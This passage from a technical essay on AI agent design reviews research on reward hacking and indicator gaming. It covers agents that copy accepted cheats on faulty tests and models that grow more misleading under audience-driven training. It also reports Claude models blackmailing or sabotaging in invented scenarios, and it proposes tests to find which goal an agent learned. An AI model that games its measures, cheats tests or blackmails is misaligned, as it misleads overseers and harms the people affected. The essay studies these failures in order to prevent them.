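The voters had noticed what the law did. In the deferred version, two thirds of them mentioned the removal in their reasons, and showing them the full program didn't close the gap. The two versions differ in more than presentation, since a deferred removal hurts nobody yet. But Rehm also added a truthful line that named the future victim. Approval fell by 38.6 percentage points when the line named the voter, and by only 5.5 when it named another agent.

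This suggests that a written warning about delayed harm to others may have little effect on an agent. Showing the disk-clearing agent the billing program's failure in a simulation might work better. Rehm's votes are only indirect evidence for this, and removing a member when resources are scarce can save the rest of the group, so a vote to remove someone isn't always the worse choice.

### Moral instructions and a price for avoiding harm

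Pan and others compared moral prompts with penalties in 2023, using a set of 134 text adventures called MACHIAVELLI. Labels on each choice record whether it involves harms such as deception, stealing or killing. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games. One agent learned by reinforcement learning from the game's points. A second learned the same way, but with a penalty on the estimated value of any action that a classifier judged harmful:

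$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \quad \text{if the action looks harmful}$$

A small language model, Llama 2 7B, played with and without a moral statement in its prompt. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried their own method, which makes harmful choices less likely during play without changing the trained agent.

| Agent | Violations (random play = 100) | Game points |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 12.0 |
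| Trained on points | 162 | 29.7 |
| Trained on points with a harm penalty | 106 | 27.7 |
| Trained on points, choices filtered during play | 100 | 15.6 |
| Language model | 104 | 12.8 |
| Language model with moral prompt | 97 | 12.4 |

The penalty removed about a third of the violations and reduced the points earned by only 7%. The moral prompt reduced violations by 6%, but this is weak evidence about prompting in general, because the language model hardly played better than chance.

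Newer models respond much more strongly to a moral instruction. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine language models drive tractors to harvest corn. When an animal stood in the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually used two units. One version of the instructions included morality, without defining it, among the factors in the team's score, while the other mentioned only the harvest and teamwork.

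Both versions showed the model the same animal and the same amount of fuel needed to avoid it. Five of the six reasoning models killed animals in fewer than 6% of encounters when the instructions included morality, but all six killed them in more than 84% when the instructions left it out. Misunderstanding can't explain this, because the models almost always steered around rocks, which damaged the tractor. Sparing the animals didn't take much fuel either, since no tractor ever ran out.

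So showing these models the harm made little difference until the instructions gave them a reason to avoid it. The instructions without morality may have discouraged mercy, though, because they described driving over anything except a rock as carrying no penalty. Models may also treat harm to people differently.

The effect of the moral instruction was also fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised the kill rate from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brazilek and colleagues ruled out length as the cause because irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

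Some models react to harm that nobody has asked them to avoid. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared writing and translation that models produced with and without information linking the work to a harmful cause. Judges preferred the work for the harmful cause in only 40.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The comparisons excluded outright refusals, so the models were doing the job, but worse. This is evidence that showing a model the harm can act on a disposition it already has, without any new reward, but a designer would usually prefer an agent that objects openly.

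### When the number becomes the target

Indicator gaming means improving a reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. Suppose a designer shows the disk-clearing agent how many scheduled programs failed last week and asks it to keep the number low. The agent could protect the billing files, or it could cancel the billing program so that it no longer runs and can't be counted as a failure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines the related term reward hacking more narrowly, as behavior that raises the measured reward while lowering the true one.

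A language model can do this without further training. It keeps revising its work in response to incomplete or faulty feedback in its input, and drifts away from what its designers wanted. Pan and others drew attention to such feedback loops in 2024, and *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, calls the result in-context reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of agents that become more toxic as they try to increase engagement on social media.

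In that example, the agent writes a post, people react, and the number of reactions enters its input. It then writes the next post to resemble the ones that did well. If insults get more reactions, each round makes them a little more likely, and nothing in the loop measures or discourages toxicity. Because the agent's own actions produce its later observations, it gets repeated chances to exploit even a small flaw in the indicator.

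The number can also come from another model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its work and another graded it. The grade could keep rising while the true quality fell. Faulty tests have a similar effect on code. *COBALT* reports that even recent models often follow incorrect test results, and that including such results in training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

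### Training on what an audience likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when an audience's reactions enter training. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story $a$, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people explained what they thought of them and chose one. Training then made the winning message $m_y$ more likely. In a second version, the model also learned to predict each person's comments $t_i$:

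$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

This changes the training signal as well as giving the model information, so it doesn't test a display alone. The table gives the results of the second version. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
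|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The increases are large in relative terms but mostly small in absolute ones, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. (For sales and elections, the paper's summary pairs gains and harms from different training runs, which the table avoids.)

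The simulated people based their choices only on the messages, so a false but attractive claim could win. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people also found the trained Llama model's pitches more persuasive than the untrained model's, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons.

### Seeing a cheat succeed

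Agents can also learn a shortcut from a report of what happened to other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one.

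Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table brings together its results from several of them.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| Teammates' honest programs | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
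| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Nobody changed the agents' rewards or asked them to copy their teammates. The record was also accurate, since the cheats had passed the check. Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. Agents may have taken the label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same program more often when it was labeled "accepted". The record also showed them a working method for passing a test that no honest program could pass, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too.

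*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found a similar tendency when agents divided resources among members of groups. All fifteen models followed the behavior they had seen in their own group, whether that was favoring the group, treating everyone equally or favoring outsiders.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem whose record contained no cheats, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when those networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends a lot on the problem.

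It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that this may not hold elsewhere, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied such tricks far more often than GPT-5.5.

### What separates the helpful displays from the harmful ones

The helpful displays showed agents an effect of their behavior, such as a shrinking lake or a violation they had just committed. Agents could improve the reading only by changing what they did to the lake or the grid. In the harmful cases, the display showed success at the task itself, in the form of reactions, an audience's choice or a passed test. Agents were trying to achieve that success and could do so through a shortcut.

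Showing an agent the harm it does, even accurately, isn't enough to prevent that harm if it doesn't matter to the agent. The HarvestBench models couldn't fake the animal's presence, but they usually drove over the animal when they weren't given the moral instruction.

These comparisons involve different models and tasks, and none of the experiments varied all the conditions separately. Vaid comes closest to isolating the effect of making a number the target. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents in teams, who did not read that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Having teammates could also have affected the result, but lone agents who did not read the sentence had rarely cheated either.

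### Safeguards and their limits

A designer can start by measuring the effect in a way the agent can't influence. For the disk-clearing agent, the scaffold could keep its own list of scheduled programs, made before the job, and check that each one still runs and produces its usual output. Canceling the billing program would show up as a failure. But the list has to cover the programs that matter. Keeping the agent away from the check also may not be enough, since Vaid's agents could cheat without editing the tests, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the tests expected.

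Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. An agent can't tailor its work to tests it can't see, but hidden tests can also be wrong, and they give the agent less help in finding honest mistakes. The designer should also let the agent report that a target is impossible, without scoring an honest report as a failure.

Correcting a misleading success before other agents see it also helps. When the record had no labels, two honest warnings reduced cheating from 61 of 80 agents to 2, but most agents ignored a warning once the cheat had been accepted. Admitting that an indicator is faulty can also help. A note that the test was known to be wrong cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Removing rejected cheats from the record seems sensible, since agents copied those too, but Vaid didn't test it.

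Starting a fresh conversation can break some loops. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated on the next problem, close to the 32% that cheated after an empty record. But the new agent may lose useful information.

When an agent has to pursue a number such as engagement, the designer can track a likely harm separately and stop the loop if it rises. For example, people could rate a sample of the posts for toxicity. Showing that rating to the agent as a second target would give it another number to game. If the audience's choices feed into training, the audience should see the facts that the messages are supposed to reflect. El and Zou didn't try this, but an audience member who had read the product description could have penalized the invented claim about silicone.

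If the display relies on a moral instruction, the designer should test it with the complete set of instructions the agent will use, because four lines about a tractor were enough to weaken the moral instruction's effect. The test should include cases where the agent has to give something up to avoid the harm, and cases where its input contains an example of someone causing the harm and succeeding. If even one failure is unacceptable, the designer should block the action, because even the best results with Gemini in DECIDE-SIM included several violations in every setting.

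## Testing which goal the agent learned

Suppose the designer of the disk-clearing agent uses both remedies. During training, the agent sees a gauge showing how many scheduled programs its deletions have broken, and it loses points for each one. After several thousand practice jobs, it almost never breaks a program. The agent may have learned to avoid breaking programs, but an agent with a different goal could produce the same record.

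### Three goals with the same training record

The agent may have learned to avoid breaking programs, however it finds out about the danger. It may instead have learned to keep the gauge's reading low, whatever happens to the programs. Or it may have learned a habit that coincided with both, such as sparing any folder named "archive", as described earlier.

As long as the gauge is accurate and the needed files stay in "archive", all three agents delete the same files and earn the same reward, so the designer has to find or build situations where they would act differently.

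### Coins, cheese and keys

The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin was one of the first demonstrations of this problem in deep reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Placing it randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more reliably, and a larger share helped more. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end got it more often than that, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

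They then tested whether the agent had instead learned to go to the wall at the end of the level or to keep moving right. They let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so it had learned to move right.

The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a coin there didn't noticeably change them. A designer who examined only the critic would therefore have got the agent's goal wrong.

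Agents in other games learned different substitutes. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening each one used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

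Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. They also tried out a formula for telling a wrong goal from plain incompetence. If $\tau$ is a record of what the agent did and $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each possible goal $R$, the formula compares

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

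with the probability of the same record under policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of pursuing some goal, while one that got stuck had a probability of 7%. The formula needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes too hard to calculate in larger worlds, so a designer will usually have to check competence in a simpler way.

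### Training on the cases that separate two goals

Although 2% of levels can make such a difference, including a few unusual servers in the training set may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where the intended goal and the substitute require different behavior, and scale the return to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

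Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the agent may have the wrong goal. Suppose 1% of the training levels separate the goals and training stops within 0.02 of the best average return. The wrong goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training could still produce an agent with that goal. If 90% of the levels in deployment separate the goals, and the wrong goal can lower the return by at least 0.8 on each, the agent could lose at least 0.72 on average.

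Their remedy is to train for the worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the gap between its return and the best possible return there:

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, no matter how rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels. This version of the result assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

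The experiments compared ordinary training with this approach in three grid worlds and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows the approximate share ordinary training needed before agents pursued the intended goal.

| World | Intended goal | Substitute | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
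| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels where the agent seems to be doing much worse than it could, and train on those more often. In the world with cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced the intended goal when only 1% of the levels distinguished between the goals. The best version also edited levels to create similar ones and used the exact maximum return for each level. It produced the intended goal in all three worlds at every nonzero percentage of distinguishing levels tested.

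Designers usually don't know the maximum return. In the world with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the maximum from the highest return seen so far. Chests were rarer on the separating levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the agent could do.

The designer of the disk-clearing agent could use a similar search to find practice servers where the agent does badly, such as ones with needed files outside "archive". But the search depends on the reward being correct on those servers, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If the penalty doesn't cover some kind of damage, that damage won't add to the regret the search measures.

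### What earlier training leaves behind

When training doesn't separate two goals, it would help to know which one the agent is likely to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with agents that had to reach a colored shape in a maze. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents.

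The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The objects came in 24 combinations of color and shape, some new to the agents, giving 276 possible pairs. Each agent saw every pair in 100 mazes.

The agents' training hadn't taught them how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. If the agent reaches one of the two objects, the probability that it goes to $A$ and not $B$ is

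$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never seen in training.

Shape usually affected these preferences more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents also kept favoring features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When both goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the new feature much less than they would have otherwise.

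Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training then closes any gap to the target by raising the values of the object's color and shape by equal amounts.

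| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent first trained on a red cross already values a red diamond at 2, which is 2 points less than the reward. Training on the red diamond then adds 1 point each to red and diamond. An agent first trained on a black cross gives a red diamond no value, so diamond ends up with twice as much value as it does for the first agent. In both cases, the cross keeps its value although it no longer earns a reward.

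The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. With a single set of 57 fitted parameters, it described 298 agents well, including some trained with distracting objects. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

### The case for showing consequences early

This suggests that a designer should show consequences clearly and from the start. Suppose the disk-clearing agent first trains without any information about crashes, on servers where sparing "archive" is enough to avoid the penalty. If the designer later adds a list of the programs that read each folder, the agent already avoids the penalty, so further training will do little to make it use the list. If the list is there from the beginning, the agent can learn to use it before it gets into the habit of going by the folder's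 name.

The evidence that the order of training matters is fairly weak. A version of Brown and Young's model that ignores the order fits the agents almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between them. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used one type of network. Their agents learned to approach colored shapes, which is very different from learning to avoid a crash that happens on Friday.

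It is also hard to predict which features an agent will find salient. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape in that maze.

A clear gauge may itself become the goal. In the simple model, suppose training always presents the gauge and the effect together, and the agent learns about the gauge four times as fast as about the effect. The gauge ends up with 3.2 of the 4 points of value and the effect with 0.8. Something similar happened in the keys and chests game, which displayed the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those keys instead of opening chests.

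A designer could hide the gauge or make it wrong in some training runs, while still basing the penalty on real damage. An agent whose goal was the gauge reading would then lose reward in training. The experiments with ordinary training suggest that these runs should make up at least several percent of the total, although those experiments did not test gauges.

### The same answers in a different context

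The text around a training example can change what a language model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of bad behavior, but added an instruction asking for that behavior. After training, they removed the instruction, and the models showed the behavior less often than models trained on the same answers without the instruction.

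Their experiment closest to the gauge problem used restaurant reviews. A model based on Llama 3 8B learned to score each review from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. A model could therefore do quite well by looking for mentions of ambiance instead of judging the review. The test data reversed the pattern, so this shortcut led to wrong answers.

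Adding an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance made the trained model much more accurate on the reversed data. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading pattern. Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, helped much less, so the improvement didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

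This is probably because the instruction already makes the model give the answer in the training data, so training has less to change and the model doesn't need to develop the shortcut as a general tendency. In line with this, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced the behavior in the untrained model, so their effect before training couldn't be used to choose between them.

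The method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations where the user's answer to a math problem was always right. Telling it to "behave" as if the answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but replacing "behave" with "respond" greatly weakened the effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behavior, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

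Some prompts can also bring the unwanted behavior back. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious. When tested without that message, the models almost never showed broader misbehavior. But telling them they were evil easily brought it back, and even telling them they wrote secure code brought back some of it.

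This is a reason to test the disk-clearing agent without its gauge. If the gauge is present whenever training rewards careful behavior, the agent may learn to be careful only when it sees the gauge. That is an inference from a different kind of training, because Wichers and colleagues trained their models to copy written answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

### Teaching the reasons for an action

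In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in invented situations where an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first tried to reduce this behavior by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the agent always did the right thing. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

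They then produced new answers to these situations using instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The agent again did the right thing in every example, but now explained why more often. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the training text to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the model itself had no chance to misbehave. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer in the examples to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%.

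Training on situations that resembled the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits of the model's behavior. Training on the advice examples improved both. This suggests that designers should not train an agent on the same cases they use to test its goal. Once the agent has practiced on those cases, passing the test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in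 environments that encourage it.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on larger models. Researchers could already measure all ten problems, which makes them easier to correct than a goal nobody has thought to test for.

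### Whether an agent pursues its reward

Alternatively, the agent may care about the reward itself. It would then avoid breaking programs because it expects to lose points, and would stop being careful if it learned that nobody was deducting them any more. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such an agent.

Training may lead an agent to pursue the reward itself. An agent that works out how it is being graded can do well in every training situation, including those that separate the intended goal from a substitute. An agent whose goal is tied to corners or folder names loses points in those situations. The more varied the training, the greater the advantage of pursuing the reward. Tests on OpenAI's o3 fit this view, since its behavior followed its beliefs about the grader more closely as training went on.

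Alexander Turner's later view, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, suggests the opposite. An agent that gets points for sparing "archive" becomes more likely to spare "archive", whether or not it has a concept of a grader. The maze experiments support this. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward, and Brown and Young's agents still favored features that no longer earned reward.

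Those agents were small networks trained only on mazes and simple games, and they probably couldn't represent a grader. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about tests, grading and training, so it can develop thoughts about the grader. If those thoughts lead to a high reward, training will strengthen them too. Supporters of the two views can therefore agree about the mechanism and still disagree about how often such thoughts occur and how much they help.

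A designer can test which goal an agent learned by changing its beliefs about grading while keeping the harm the same. For example, in some runs a language-model agent can read that the check for broken programs has been switched off. An agent that cares about the effects of its actions should be as careful as before.

### A test with four groups

The following proposed test for separating these goals combines elements of earlier experiments. Jiang and colleagues compared agents with and without a displayed running cost and a penalty, but measured how well the agents kept to a limit, not which goal they had learned. Wichers and colleagues tested their models with a misleading pattern reversed, but their training used no gauge or penalty.

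The designer trains four groups of agents on the disk job and rewards them all for free space. The groups differ in whether they see the gauge and whether they are penalized for breaking programs. Everything else stays the same, including the instructions and the amount of training. Every agent can also run a command that lists which programs read a folder. Without this command, an agent that loses its gauge might do harm because it has no way of knowing about it.

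In training, the needed files are always in "archive". On the test servers, "archive" holds only useless files and the needed ones are elsewhere. The designer then runs each group in three conditions:

1. The gauge is gone.
2. The gauge is there but stays at zero, even when the agent breaks a program. Error messages from the broken program appear in the output of the agent's next command.
3. The gauge works, but the agent can also cause a kind of harm that the gauge doesn't report, such as deleting the only copy of a colleague's photographs. The folder's contents make it clear what the files are.

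The table shows what to expect from agents with each kind of goal.

| Attached to | Gauge gone | Gauge stuck at zero | Harm the gauge doesn't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect | Looks up which programs need the files and spares them | Sees the errors, stops deleting and checks | Spares the photographs if it avoids damage in general, but not if it only avoids breaking programs |
| The gauge | Deletes needed and useless files alike | Continues deleting | Deletes the photographs |
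| The habit | Spares the useless files in "archive" and deletes needed ones elsewhere | Does the same | Spares "archive" and deletes the photographs |

The designer should first tell a copy of each agent to protect every program and see whether it can. If it can't, its failures in the test may come from a lack of skill rather than from the goal it learned. For agents that don't understand instructions, the designer can instead briefly train a copy on the test servers with a strong penalty.

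An agent whose goal is to avoid harm might still cause it by trusting a stuck gauge. If an agent does harm while the gauge is stuck, the designer can repeat the test with a note saying that the gauge is broken. An agent that had been misled should then check for damage itself, while an agent whose goal is a low reading has no reason to. The designer can also set the gauge to a high reading when nothing is wrong and give the agent a command that resets it. Using the command without looking for damage would suggest indicator gaming.

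The groups that trained without a gauge are also useful in the second condition, because any change in their behavior shows how agents react to an unfamiliar number in their input. The same number might affect the other groups similarly, regardless of what they learned about it.

Comparing the groups shows what each remedy did. If agents with only the gauge do less harm than agents with neither remedy, they probably already had some disposition to avoid it. Agents with both remedies might do much less harm in ordinary use than agents with only the penalty, but the two groups might do equal harm once the gauge is removed. In that case, the gauge helped the agents act well without giving them a better goal. This would match the example of the machine that wears out, where the gauge made a better policy possible and the penalty gave the agent a reason to follow it.

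The designer should rely on what the agents do in these tests rather than on their explanations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a careful-sounding explanation may leave out the reasoning that led to the action.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose that, with the gauge gone, agents trained with only the penalty break something in 30% of runs, and agents trained with both remedies do so in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

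$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_2 = 0.15$,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.1275)}{0.0225} \approx 118$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 121, so about 120 runs per group in each condition is a reasonable target. With four groups, three test conditions and a set of ordinary runs for comparison, the total is 1,920 runs.

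To find out whether the gauge matters more with the penalty than without it, the designer has to compare the gauge's effect in the two cases. Detecting a 15-point gap between those effects takes roughly twice as many runs in each group as detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. The designer should also choose the main comparisons beforehand. Comparing every pair of groups in all three conditions means 18 comparisons, and at the 5% level, about one would appear significant by chance if the groups were all the same.

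These numbers assume that the runs are independent. If all 120 come from one trained agent, they measure that agent well but say little about the training method, since another copy trained from a different random start might learn something else. The designer should therefore train several copies for each group. If each copy makes $m$ runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same copy, the total has to increase by a factor of

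$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 10 runs per copy and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 230 runs from 23 copies. Training that many copies is affordable for agents in a small simulated world, but expensive for large language models. A company that can afford to train only one model can still use the three conditions to learn about the model it plans to deploy. If that model does no harm in 120 independent runs of one condition, its true rate of harm in that condition could still be as high as about 2.5%, since a model with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of doing no harm in all 120 runs.
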